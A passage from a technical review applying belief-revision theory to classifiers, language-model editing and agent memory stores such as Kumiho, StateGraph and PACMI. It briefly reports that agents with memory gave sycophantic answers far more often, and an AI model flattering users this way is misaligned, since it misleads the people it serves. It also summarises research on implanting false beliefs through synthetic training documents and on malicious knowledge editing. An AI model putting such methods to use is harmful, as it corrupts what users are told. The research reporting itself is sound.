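The gap can grow with every piece of feedback. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring it, for instance through τ-coherence, and using the result as a sign that the model needs retraining. In the example, the user's rule covers two of the four recorded kinds of applicant, and the model agrees with it on one, so the rule is only 0.5-coherent. The bank can calculate this only if it keeps the original records, because development removed the data rule that exposed the disagreement. The revised knowledge base is therefore consistent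 even though it misdescribes the model. The theorem no longer applies because the remaining data rules don't record all the model's known decisions.

In the other two settings, the revised rules are fully coherent with the recorded decisions. However, both revisions also add approvals for applicants without a steady income, and the bank has no records of how the model treats these applicants. The bank would have to run the model on such cases to check whether the rules agree with it.

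A retrained model may still reject the applicants whom the user wanted to approve. If the model is a decision tree or a random forest, the bank can instead rectify it with the user's rule, which guarantees that the corrected model will approve every applicant with savings. Schwind and colleagues list other classifiers that researchers have translated into exact circuits, including boosted trees, some Bayesian networks and binary neural networks. If a model has no such translation, the bank can revise the description but has no comparable guarantee about the model itself.

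Rago and Martinez analyze which conditions suit which setting, but they do not build an operator that revises a knowledge base or report a study with users. They expect standard methods such as partial meet revision to need little modification in the development setting. For the other settings, they point to methods that protect some rules from revision or accept only part of the input, possibly in combination. They treat each piece of feedback separately and leave feedback that arrives over time, or from several users, to future work on repeated revision.

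## Editing what a language model believes

Rectification requires translating the classifier into an exact circuit, which is not practical for a large language model. Developers can instead use model editing, which changes the weights directly. In standard tests, editing methods nearly always change the answer to the question they target. They are much less reliable at changing the answers that should follow from the new one, and a long series of edits can damage the rest of the model.

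### How an edit changes the weights

An editing method treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Danielle Darrieux", "mother language" and "French". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the dominant approach, *locate-then-edit*. To make a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", an editor takes three steps:

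1. Find the token and the layer where a change has the most effect on the answer. The token is often the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Take the activations k that this token produces just before a weight matrix W in that layer. Search for activations m just after W that would make the model answer "English".
3. Find a change Δ to the matrix that makes (W + Δ)k as close as possible to m, while keeping the outputs for a sample of unrelated inputs close to their old values.

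ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are well-known methods of this kind. None of the three steps identifies which of the model's other beliefs conflict with the new fact.

Researchers usually test an edit for four properties. *Reliability* means that the model gives the new answer to the original question, and *generalisation* means that it also gives that answer when the question is worded differently. *Locality* means that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and *portability* means that it can use the new fact in reasoning.

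### Twelve open problems

Hase and colleagues, who treat model editing as a form of belief revision, list twelve open problems with it under three heads:

- *Defining the task.* The right conclusion depends on the model's background beliefs. Several repairs may fit the new fact, and the consequences of a drastic edit may be unknown. An edit request does not name a source or give any context. Making beliefs coherent also takes computing time that an AI agent could spend on its other goals.
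- *Building benchmarks.* Merely probable consequences are hard to label, and many test sentences are too vague to be true or false. Most benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, although users mainly want to correct errors.
- *Assuming editable beliefs.* A model may have no beliefs of its own, or no learned procedure for revising them. It can also express 80% confidence either in its token probabilities or in words, and editors do not know which of these to change.

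As in the example of John and Pedro, an edit can leave several possible repairs. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they may both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from a third country. A benchmark would normally check the model's probability for "Obama is American", but there is no agreed value. Simple denials raise the same difficulty. An edit denying that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't supply the new address. With a ranking function, the ranks would determine the answer. If "both American" and "both Canadian" tied for the lowest rank, the reasoner would believe only that one of the two is true. However, two models with different ranks could give different answers without either making a mistake.

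Other edits have consequences that nobody can list, so nobody can write down the correct answers for a test. One example from Hase and colleagues is telling a model that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether the Apollo missions would then have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues want editing methods to handle such cases, because a method that can change a model's most basic beliefs should be able to change any of them. The goal that a model should accept any edit is close to the Success postulate and meets the same objection, which is that a model that talks to the public should sometimes reject what it is told. Current benchmarks do not distinguish a trusted developer's correction from a stranger's lie.

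Even ordinary edits are difficult when their consequences are merely probable. Suppose biologists discover a species and a developer adds the fact that it is a vertebrate. This should change the model's probability that the species is venomous, but it is unclear by how much. Experts may reasonably disagree, and people are often bad at stating probabilities. Averaging their answers can make things worse. If half of them say 10% and half say 70%, the average is 40%, which nobody believes. Ranks could represent a belief that the species is not venomous, but someone would still have to decide whether the evidence supports that belief.

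Whether a model has beliefs of its own also matters for editing. If the model imitates the many people who wrote its training text, an edit may change what it writes in the voice of one speaker but not another. However, developers also train models to give truthful answers that don't contradict each other, and some philosophers think this is enough for a model to have its own beliefs. Hase and colleagues consider it unknown how much effect such training has. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, because the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep any beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training data instead of trying to be consistent.

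### Comparing edits with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database, and trained a language model from scratch on sentences about it to get a benchmark with known answers. The corpus contains 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 facts. It uses ten relations in five pairs, and the first relation in each pair affects the second. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupation.

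The corpus is deliberately noisy. It states each fact in ten sentences, at least six of which name the correct object. It also contains sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences that call a statement true or false. The model, which has 83 million parameters, memorised more than 90% of the facts after about five passes through the corpus.

The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian agent that learns from the same corpus by counting. Suppose there are three schools, A, B and C, and that eight sentences say Arthur Green went to A and two say he went to B. The agent starts with one imaginary observation of each school, so its probabilities are 9/13 for A, 3/13 for B and 1/13 for C. If an edit request then says that Green went to C, the agent counts it as 227 new sentences, the number needed to raise the probability of C to 0.95. This weight plays the same role as firmness in Spohn's rule.

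The agent then works out how likely Green is to have each occupation. For each school, it multiplies the probability that a graduate has that occupation by the probability that Green went there, and it adds the results across schools. If 60% of C's graduates are politicians but only 4% of A's and B's are, the probability that Green is a politician rises from 0.08 to 0.57.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with *LoRA*, which trains a small correction to add to the weight matrices. They used rank-1 corrections, the simplest kind, and trained for 40 steps on each edit. Earlier studies had found LoRA competitive with methods such as ROME. About half of the 5,000 edits contradicted the corpus, and the rest reinforced it. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal agent's.

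| Question | All edits, before | All edits, after | Edits that should change a related answer, before | Edits that should change a related answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

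When an edit should have changed a related answer, the model got that answer right in only 1% of cases. In one example, the edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates was educated. This should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference. The average gap between the model's probability and the agent's grew from 0.34 to 0.59 for related facts like this, while it shrank from 0.20 to 0.04 for the edited facts themselves.

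The edits also did not carry over to logical consequences. A model should give the same probability to a statement and to the claim that the statement is true. Across all edits, the average gap between these two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52. The errors for "not", "and" and "or" hardly changed, at about 0.22, 0.34 and 0.21.

These logical results are weak evidence about editing, because the errors were already large before the edit. The model seems never to have learned what the connectives mean. The 1% result is stronger evidence, but it has a similar weakness. Before the edit, the model could have answered questions about occupations from memory, without learning that occupation depends on education. In that case, it had no conditional belief for the edit to draw on. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

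### Consequences in larger models

Locate-then-edit methods still often failed to produce the right consequences in later studies, which used models up to about 800 times as large. Liu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with nine recent methods and tested them with negated questions. After an edit from "French" to "English", the models also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Every method failed this test on all four datasets. The models gave the same answer even when the edit itself said that her mother language was *not* English. All the methods also did much worse when the models were asked whether the new fact was true or false.

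Liu and colleagues suspect that such edits merely link the name to the new word, so that the words in between, including "not", hardly matter. If so, the edit has not added a belief in the sense of belief revision theory, because accepting a sentence excludes accepting its negation.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how edits affect neighbouring facts. For example, if an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. On average across five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. These figures come from GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. The damage was greatest where the facts to be preserved lay close together in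 the model's internal representations. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses similar information about overlapping representations to predict where side effects will occur, so developers know what to check after an edit.

Huang and colleagues' own method plans the changes for a new fact and its consequences together before it alters any weights. It rejects the edit if the planned changes would not produce the intended answers. Huang and colleagues report improvements of at least 7% in both spreading changes and preserving other facts. Like credibility-limited revision, the method gives up Success, but it rejects edits because they are hard to carry out, not because the new claims are hard to believe.

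Another approach is to train the model on many documents instead of a single sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned each description into 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

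The trained model used most of the claims when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs, and it usually defended them when challenged. AlphaEdit often implanted only one aspect of a claim. But a model trained with the document method to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law was also inconsistent. It used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. One would expect this if an edit changed the model's answers in some contexts but not in others.

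The method also does not solve the problem of choosing among several repairs. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues choose between such repairs in the description, before training begins, and the training can then spread the chosen repair through the model.

### What repeated edits destroy

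Developers need to make many corrections in practice, but even the usual scores for a single edit are too high, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. On questions that Llama-2-7B had previously got wrong, six methods produced correct answers 38.5% of the time, while published tests report about 96%. Those tests feed the model the correct earlier words of an answer and cut the answer off at the right length. When the answer isn't cut off, an edited model may continue with an error, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

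Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. Averaged over all six methods, the edited models answered correctly 9.3% of the time. Simple fine-tuning reached 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. On average, the models kept 21.3% of their answers to unrelated questions. One method, GRACE, preserved all of them by storing edits in a separate module, but only about 2% of its edits worked. When the researchers added edits with MEMIT in batches of 20, each new batch weakened the earlier ones.

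This violates the AGM postulates. If a new fact conflicts with nothing the reasoner believes, Vacuity requires the reasoner to keep all its beliefs, including those from earlier revisions. The postulates also imply that learning two compatible facts one after the other gives the same result as learning them together. But MEMIT worked best when it made all edits in a single batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) likewise finds that batch editing preserves a model's general abilities better than sequential editing.

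Recent papers explain the damage and reduce it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that general abilities depend on a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their method protects these directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that successful methods for long series of edits share a normalisation step, which keeps the changes small and reduces interference between them. Removing this step leads to immediate collapse.

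| Work | Edits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Memorization* (2025) | 100 medical facts | Llama models edited with MEMIT score 0 on two general benchmarks, while AlphaEdit preserves most abilities |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN* | 3,000 | Their method preserves general knowledge and mathematics scores in Gemma2, Qwen3 and Llama3.1, while others deteriorate |
| *HiEdit* (2026) | Up to 20,000 | Other methods decline sharply on most general tasks after 5,000 edits, while its own stays close to the unedited Llama-3-8B on most tasks after 10,000 |

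Collapse is therefore not inevitable, though most of the good results come from the methods' developers. These results also don't show that a model's beliefs are consistent after editing. A model may keep its mathematics score after 10,000 edits and still hold thousands of old beliefs that contradict the new ones. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) comes closer to testing consistency, with questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy on these questions falls as edits accumulate, including in GPT-series models.

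### Supplying the facts as text

Some researchers prefer to leave the weights unchanged and give the model new facts as text, in the prompt or in an external store. Hase and colleagues discuss a critique by Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad, who argue that language models are poorly suited to storing editable knowledge and recommend work on alternatives such as updating the documents a model retrieves.

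Some evidence supports this view. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change weights scored below 50% on RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of edits, and that prompting did better. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested KBEVO, a system that reasons with facts from a structured store, after replacing the facts behind up to 356 examples with false ones. KBEVO used the replacement facts in multi-step reasoning without retraining and clearly outperformed a rival system, Search-R1.

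The replacement facts in that experiment did not conflict with each other, so KBEVO did not have to choose between repairs. If a user adds only "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots" to a store, the store still lists one man as American and the other as Canadian, and a person or program has to decide which entry to remove. Storing the fact that a new species is a vertebrate also does not determine the probability that it is venomous.

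Putting a new claim in the prompt also leaves the old beliefs in the model's weights. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in the prompt, Llama used them in its work but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Abandoning a claim in this way is a failure if the claim is a developer's correction, but an advantage if it is a lie. The system needs information about who supplied the text and how far to trust them in order to tell a correction from a lie.

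### Choosing what to give up

No published editing method appears to use ranking functions, epistemic entrenchment or any other explicit plausibility ordering to choose which of a language model's old beliefs to give up. The closest is a training method that Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, developed. It has four steps:

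1. Start with a statement and have the model generate others that follow from it or contradict it.
2. Ask the model how probable each statement is.
3. Consider every consistent way of labelling the statements true or false, and choose the most probable one.
4. Train the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model starts with "Sydney is the capital of Australia", to which it assigns a probability of 40%, and generates the contradicting statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", to which it assigns 90%. Accepting only Sydney scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, accepting only Canberra scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and rejecting both scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The method chooses the labelling with the highest score, so it gives up the statement about Sydney. This is the same as choosing the lowest sum of penalties, because the negative logarithm of each score is such a sum, much like a rank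 in a c-representation.

The third step improved accuracy in an experiment with Llama-2-7B. The model judged 71.7% of a set of factual claims correctly with ordinary prompting, 77.5% after training without the consistency check, and 83.5% after the full training.

When editing a model, Akyürek and colleagues instead fix the new fact as true and discard any generated statement that is inconsistent with it. If a developer wanted the model to believe that the capital is Sydney, the method would discard the statement about Canberra, however high a probability the model assigned it. This resolves simple conflicts, but if the new fact conflicts only with several old beliefs together, as in the example of John and Pedro, the method has no step for deciding which of them to discard.

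The results on plausibility suggest that a language model's beliefs differ in ways an ordering could capture. Slocum and colleagues found that claims that contradict basic knowledge are harder to establish than obscure ones. *Benchmarking Safety Risks* similarly reports that plausible real-world updates are easier to add than counterfactual ones. Both patterns resemble entrenchment, although neither paper derives a revision rule from them.

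Theoretical work on belief revision does not yet provide a practical method for editing language models. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) shows how to remove the influence of particular data using possibility functions, which are closely related to ranking functions, but applies this to beliefs about the parameters of statistical models. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) proposes postulates that allow exactly one revision in every case, and names revising the knowledge in large language models as a future application. Its current algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible worlds.

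## Keeping revisable beliefs in a store outside the model

Developers can give a language model a database to read from and write to without changing its weights. The model writes entries such as "the user prefers window seats", and a search program later copies relevant entries into the model's prompt. The database is a belief base because people can inspect each entry and a revision rule determines what happens when a new entry conflicts with an old one.

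### Revisions, tags and links in Kumiho

Park presented Kumiho in March 2026 and describes it as the first agent memory with a formal connection to AGM theory. Kumiho stores beliefs as linked records. Each topic, such as "colour preference", is an *item* with a numbered series of *revisions*. A revision records what the agent believed about the topic at one time, and nobody can change its content afterwards. A *tag* is a movable label, such as "current", that points to one revision. The belief base is the content of all tagged revisions.

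Park gives the example of a user who used to prefer warm colours and now says that they prefer cool ones. The change takes four steps:

1. The language model turns the statement into an entry with fixed fields and decides which item it belongs to.
2. Kumiho creates a second revision of that item with the content "cool tones".
3. It adds a "supersedes" link from the second revision to the first.
4. It moves the tag "current" to the second revision.

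"Warm tones" is now outside the belief base, and ordinary searches skip it. The first revision stays in the database, so an auditor can look up what the agent believed on an earlier date, or undo the change by moving the tag back. To give up a belief without replacing it, Kumiho removes the tags from every revision that contains it, or hides the whole item from ordinary searches.

Kumiho has six types of link. Besides "supersedes", the most important are "depends on", which links a belief to another that must be valid for it to be valid, and "derived from", which links a belief to its evidence. In the example, the agent has also chosen an earth-tone palette, and this choice depends on the colour preference. After the preference changes, a program can follow the links and report that the palette may need review. The palette entry stays in the belief base until the agent changes it.

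### The proofs and their assumptions

Park claims to prove the postulates K\*2 to K\*6, which are Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. Closure doesn't apply to a belief base. Park also claims two conditions on contraction from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, *Relevance* and *Core-Retainment*, and states both the same way. The reasoner may give up B in order to give up A only if B helped to support A, meaning that some set of the old beliefs doesn't imply A by itself but does once B is added.

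The proofs use a very simple logic in which the basic entries are independent, so none implies or conflicts with another. Consistency is then easy to satisfy, because even "prefers warm tones" and "prefers cool tones" can be true together. Park acknowledges that the logic cannot express a rule such as "at most one active preference per topic", and defends this as a deliberate choice. Flouris and colleagues showed in 2005 that some richer languages, the description logics behind many formal ontologies, cannot satisfy the AGM postulates.

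But the simple logic causes a problem with Vacuity. If "cool tones" does not conflict with "warm tones", Vacuity requires the agent to keep both, but Kumiho drops "warm tones" when it moves the tag. Park's proof assumes that a tag moves only when there is a conflict, but under the definition of revision it always moves. Dropping the old preference is sensible, but the example violates the postulate as Park formalises it. A logic in which the two preferences conflict would remove this problem but would require a new proof of Consistency.

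The proof of Core-Retainment has a gap too. Suppose one revision contains both "lives in Sydney" and "is vegetarian". If the agent gives up the first belief, Kumiho removes the revision's tag and the second belief also disappears, although it never supported the first. Park concedes that adding such a belief back would not imply the one the agent gave up, but treats storage in the same revision as a sufficient connection. Hansson's condition requires logical support, so the proof works only if each item holds a single belief. Kumiho lets developers store beliefs that way but does not do so by default.

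Kumiho's contraction also does not resolve conflicts that arise only from a combination of beliefs, because it removes only revisions that explicitly contain the unwanted sentence. In the example of John and Pedro, none of the four original beliefs contains "Massaguassú is in Portugal", although together they imply it. Kumiho would therefore keep all four and add "Massaguassú is in Brazil". Park accepts this limit to avoid computing logical consequences. The language model has to choose among the possible repairs.

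### Recovery

The AGM postulate Recovery concerns a reasoner who gives up a belief and later accepts it again:

K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A

According to Recovery, a reasoner that gives up A and then adds it back regains all the beliefs it had at the start. AGM contraction satisfies this because belief sets contain all their logical consequences. If a belief set contains B, it also contains "if A then B", and the reasoner never has to give up that conditional to give up A. When the reasoner adds A back, B follows again.

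Recovery can give the wrong result. Suppose an assistant reads a message saying that Ana has a daughter, and so believes that she has a child. It then discovers that the message was about a different Ana and gives up both beliefs. Later, Ana mentions collecting her child from school. Recovery requires the assistant to believe again that the child is a daughter, although its only evidence for this was about someone else.

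Kumiho violates Recovery by design. If a revision contains A, B and C and the agent gives up A, the revision loses its tag. If the agent later accepts A again, Kumiho creates a new revision that contains only A. B and C stay in the archive until someone moves the tag back, and the tag history records that step. Park argues that a store with a full history should treat the return of A as new information, not as a command to undo the earlier change. In 1987 Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM theory, described Recovery as the only basic contraction postulate open to question.

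The argument is convincing in the case of Ana's daughter, but less so for beliefs that were only added in the same revision as A. Learning that a user doesn't live in Sydney is no reason to stop believing that they are vegetarian, so the mistake is in the contraction that removed that belief.

### What Kumiho's benchmarks measure

Park's performance figures come from the developer of a product whose core server is a managed cloud service. Most measure recall, meaning whether the system finds and uses the right memory.

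| Test | What it measures | Result Park reports |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 1,540 questions | Recall of facts from long conversations | Word-overlap score of 0.447 |
| LoCoMo, 446 further questions | Refusal to answer trick questions | 97.5% |
| LoCoMo-Plus, 401 questions | Recall of a relevant earlier remark that shares no wording with the question | 93.3%, against 45.7% for the best published alternative |
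| 49 scenarios by Park | Compliance with the postulates | All passed |

Only the 49 scenarios directly test revision, and Park wrote them. They presumably use a looser notion of conflict than the proofs do, because the colour example violates Vacuity when read literally.

The recall figures also need some correction. Park calls 0.447 the highest reported score on LoCoMo's official measure, but the same comparison includes a rival system, Memobase, whose scores by question type average about 0.46 when weighted by the number of questions of each type. LoCoMo-Plus's creators reran the benchmark and got results in the mid-80% range, which is lower than Park's figure but still far ahead of the alternatives.

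The success on LoCoMo-Plus also has little to do with belief revision. When Kumiho stores a memory, a language model adds three to five imagined future situations in which the memory might matter, and these help the search program find it. It also records events and their consequences. A store could use these additions without satisfying any of the AGM postulates. For remarks more than six months old, accuracy was 37.5% in an earlier run without the additions and 84.4% with them.

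### Retracting what rests on a premise

Kumiho reports which entries depend on a changed belief, but leaves them in force. Other systems change the status of those entries automatically, as Doyle's truth maintenance systems did. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* gives an example of why this is needed. An agent believes that a user is free on Friday afternoon, and has concluded from this that a review at 3 pm is possible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, but not the review. An agent that corrects only the belief that the flight directly contradicts may still schedule the review.

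The paper's system, StateGraph, looks for likely dependencies between entries and asks a language model about each one. If the first entry were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same, would the second still hold? The answer determines the type of link:

- A *strict* link means that the second entry would fail.
- A *weak* link means that the second entry has some support from the first but would not clearly fail without it.
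- If the second entry would be unaffected, StateGraph adds no link.

When an entry fails, StateGraph follows the links. It withdraws a strictly dependent entry only if no independent reason for it remains. It marks a weakly dependent entry as uncertain unless it finds other support.

To test the system, the paper introduces StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases that its authors wrote. In 40 of them, a change affects other entries, some of them three or more steps away. The main score, F1, combines the share of affected entries that a system finds with the share of its choices that are correct.

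| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2% |
| CUPMem (reimplemented) | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6% |
| CUPMem with StateGraph's propagation | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 7.9% |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2% |

The last column measures how often a system withdraws entries that should stay. StateGraph's rate rises from 5.2% to 19.0% without the model's check on each link, and to 25.0% if StateGraph withdraws everything it reaches. Following links is therefore useful only if the system also has a way to decide where to stop.

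These results are preliminary. Only ten cases involve three or more steps, the authors ran no significance tests, and their records do not show how many times they ran each system. The same language model proposes the links, checks them and looks for other support, so it may repeat its own mistakes. StateGraph's first search finds only 62.5% of the dependencies the annotators marked. StateGraph can still score well on revision because many missed links lead to entries that should not change.

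Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as truth maintenance for memories in natural language. Yiqi Wang is the first author of this paper and of the one on StateGraph, so the two are not independent evidence. PACMI gives every entry one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Effect on search score for current questions |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current reasoning | +0.12 |
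| Needs verification | Rests on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Useful mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with up to six old entries and identifies the ones the evidence replaces. PACMI marks these as superseded and follows their links. A "supports" link changes the next entry to "needs verification", and a "used by" link changes it to "historical only". A second check looks for outdated assumptions in each question before the agent answers it. If the check finds one, it adds the old and new facts to the prompt.

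Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 cases. It made 3 errors, significantly fewer than the best alternative's 29. When PACMI didn't follow the links, it made 11 errors, which was not significantly more than 3 (p = 0.057). On the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption, removing the check for such assumptions raised errors from 3 to 50. Each case had only six old entries and the agent could see five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence even without following the links. A larger store would test the links better.

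A simpler system, in which a language model rewrote old entries whenever new evidence arrived, answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly because rewriting had destroyed the earlier values. PACMI answered all of them correctly. This is good evidence for keeping old entries and changing only their status, as Kumiho and StateGraph also do.

Doyle's programs received the reason for each belief explicitly. StateGraph has to recover the reasons from conversations, while PACMI received its links from the benchmark's annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correct states follow automatically once the links are supplied. PACMI's perfect score for finding affected entries therefore shows that the program follows links correctly, not that it could find the links in a real conversation.

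### A user moves city

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have moved from Sydney to San Francisco. The table shows six entries in the assistant's store and what should happen to each one.

| Entry | Reason for it | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Sydney | The user said so | Replace, but keep as history |
| Is in Sydney's time zone | Lives in Sydney | Drop, and replace with Pacific Time |
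| Commutes 30 minutes by train | Lives and works in Sydney | Drop, with no replacement yet |
| Has Dr Chen as a doctor | The user said so, and the clinic is in Sydney | Flag, and ask the user |
| Prefers meetings in Sydney office hours | Sydney's time zone, and a later remark that all clients are there | Keep |
| Is allergic to penicillin | The user said so | Keep |

StateGraph's rules give these results if the language model judges each link correctly. The time zone and the commute would no longer hold without the Sydney address, so their links are strict. Dr Chen might continue to treat the user by video call, so that link is weak and the entry becomes uncertain. The preferred meeting hours were originally based on the time zone, but the remark about clients now supports them independently.

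PACMI's rules are less selective. If "supports" links connect the address to the time zone and the commute, both entries need verification. If a "used by" link connects the time zone to the meeting hours, the meeting hours entry becomes "historical only", because the published procedure doesn't check whether there are other reasons to keep it. Kumiho would replace the address and list the linked entries for review. An assistant that looked up the user's time zone before finishing the review would still find Sydney's.

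StateGraph tests each link with a question about contraction, such as whether "has Dr Chen as a doctor" would survive if the assistant gave up "lives in Sydney". In AGM theory, the entrenchment ordering determines the answer, whereas StateGraph relies on the language model's judgement.

Kumiho uses the same "supersedes" link for an update, such as a move, and for a correction, such as "I never lived in Sydney, that was my brother". Its history records what the agent believed on a given date, which may differ from what was true then. PACMI's program has a separate state for contradicted entries, but the benchmark contains none.

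### Whether the stores grade their beliefs

None of these three systems uses ranks or probabilities to choose which belief to give up. PACMI's four states are ordered, but they determine how easily the search program finds an entry, not how firmly the agent believes it. StateGraph stores a confidence value with every entry, but its published rule for dependent entries depends on the strength of the link and the remaining support. In Kumiho, a language model periodically scores memories from 0 to 1 for how useful they will be, so a belief the agent is certain of can still score low.

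Park considered an entrenchment ordering for Kumiho but did not build one, so Park can argue for the two supplementary AGM postulates but not prove them. The ordering could rank beliefs by how recent they are, how many other beliefs depend on them, or how confident a language model is in them. No single criterion suits every entry. Recency should usually decide which statement of a user's preference to keep, while the amount of evidence should matter more for a technical fact.

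Some other memory systems attach degrees of confidence to beliefs. According to Park, Hindsight adjusts the confidence of its beliefs as evidence arrives, without any link to AGM theory. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) objects that a single confidence score discards the evidence behind it, so the system cannot reconstruct why the score dropped. A rank has the same limitation if the store keeps nothing else, but a store could also keep links to the evidence.

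Ranks would help with conflicts like the one about John and Pedro. If the assistant held the rule about compatriots with firmness 1 and the other three beliefs with firmness 3, a program could give up the rule. But the program would first have to recognise that the four beliefs conflict with the new one, which Kumiho's logic cannot do.

### Between the store and the agent's behaviour

Park's proofs apply only once a belief is in the database. Before that, a language model has to word the entry and choose the item it belongs to. If it stores one remark under "colour preference" and a later one under "design taste", both remain current. Park acknowledges that Extensionality therefore holds for database entries but not for what people say. Similarly, when the input is more complex than a single entry, Consistency holds only if the agent finds all the items that conflict with it.

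Existing agents often fail at this stage. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memory of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. After a revision, Hermes kept outdated values in 27% to 47% of cases. OpenJarvis preserved the scope limit for only 4% to 11% of the limited-scope proposals it had stored. The audit also found that writing a proposal to memory could make it look confirmed when the user had never accepted it.

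A model can answer wrongly even when the store is correct. Kumiho gave 27 wrong answers on LoCoMo-Plus, and for 21 of them the right memory was in the model's prompt. In one, the store recorded that a woman named Joanna had given up sugar because it made her sluggish. When the conversation turned to enjoying new desserts, the model mentioned her decision but invented a recipe for dairy-free ice cream. PACMI's three errors also came after it had correctly detected the outdated assumption.

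A true and current entry can still mislead an agent if it is irrelevant to the task. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured how often agents gave sycophantic answers, which favour what the user wants to hear. The rate was 19.3% without memory and between about 37.5% and 44.9% with it. The AGM postulates do not address this problem because they govern what an agent believes, not which beliefs it should use for a task.

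*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters, which makes AGM theory harder to apply. Suppose the assistant has replaced "Sydney" in its store, but a summary of last month's conversation still mentions the user's Sydney flat. The database operation may satisfy Success and Consistency even though the prompt contains both the old city and the new one.

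*Operative Contexts*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls the information that guides an agent's behaviour its *operative context*, and a hidden failure in it *silent contextual misalignment*. It argues that users should be able to inspect this context and help repair it, and that agents must decide which conflicts to raise before they act. For example, before booking a call, the assistant could tell the user that it is assuming Sydney time. The user could then correct the assumption even if it came from an old summary and not from the store.

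This is an argument for a design, with proposed stress tests but no evidence that the design works. StateGraph includes a related safeguard, which blocks an action and sends the plan back for revision when an entry the action depends on has failed. The correct action is annotated in 36 of StateGraph's 50 cases, but the paper omits the results on actions because the surviving records were too incomplete to reconstruct them.

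## Checking whether a system revises as the theory requires

Developers can test how a system revises its beliefs whether it keeps them in a circuit, in a network's weights or in a store. They ask what the system believes, give it new information, ask again, and compare the change with a postulate or with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. In these tests, language models usually accept new information, but they are worse at keeping other beliefs unchanged and at adjusting their confidence by the right amount.

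### Writing a test

*DeltaLogic* turns existing logic puzzles into tests of belief revision. The model first draws a conclusion from some premises. The tester then makes a minimal edit to the premises and asks whether the conclusion still stands. *ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, adds and retracts facts over several turns of a conversation.

To test the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, the tester needs two copies of the system in the same starting state, one to learn A and then B, the other to learn only B. It is not enough for two systems to give the same answers at the start, because systems with the same beliefs may revise them differently, as Abe and Bob did over the steel subsidy. Identical starting states are easy to arrange with a language model, because two conversations that begin with the same text begin in the same state. If the model has a memory store, the tester has to copy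 that too.

The table gives a sample item for each of three postulates.

| Postulate | Starting information | New information | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
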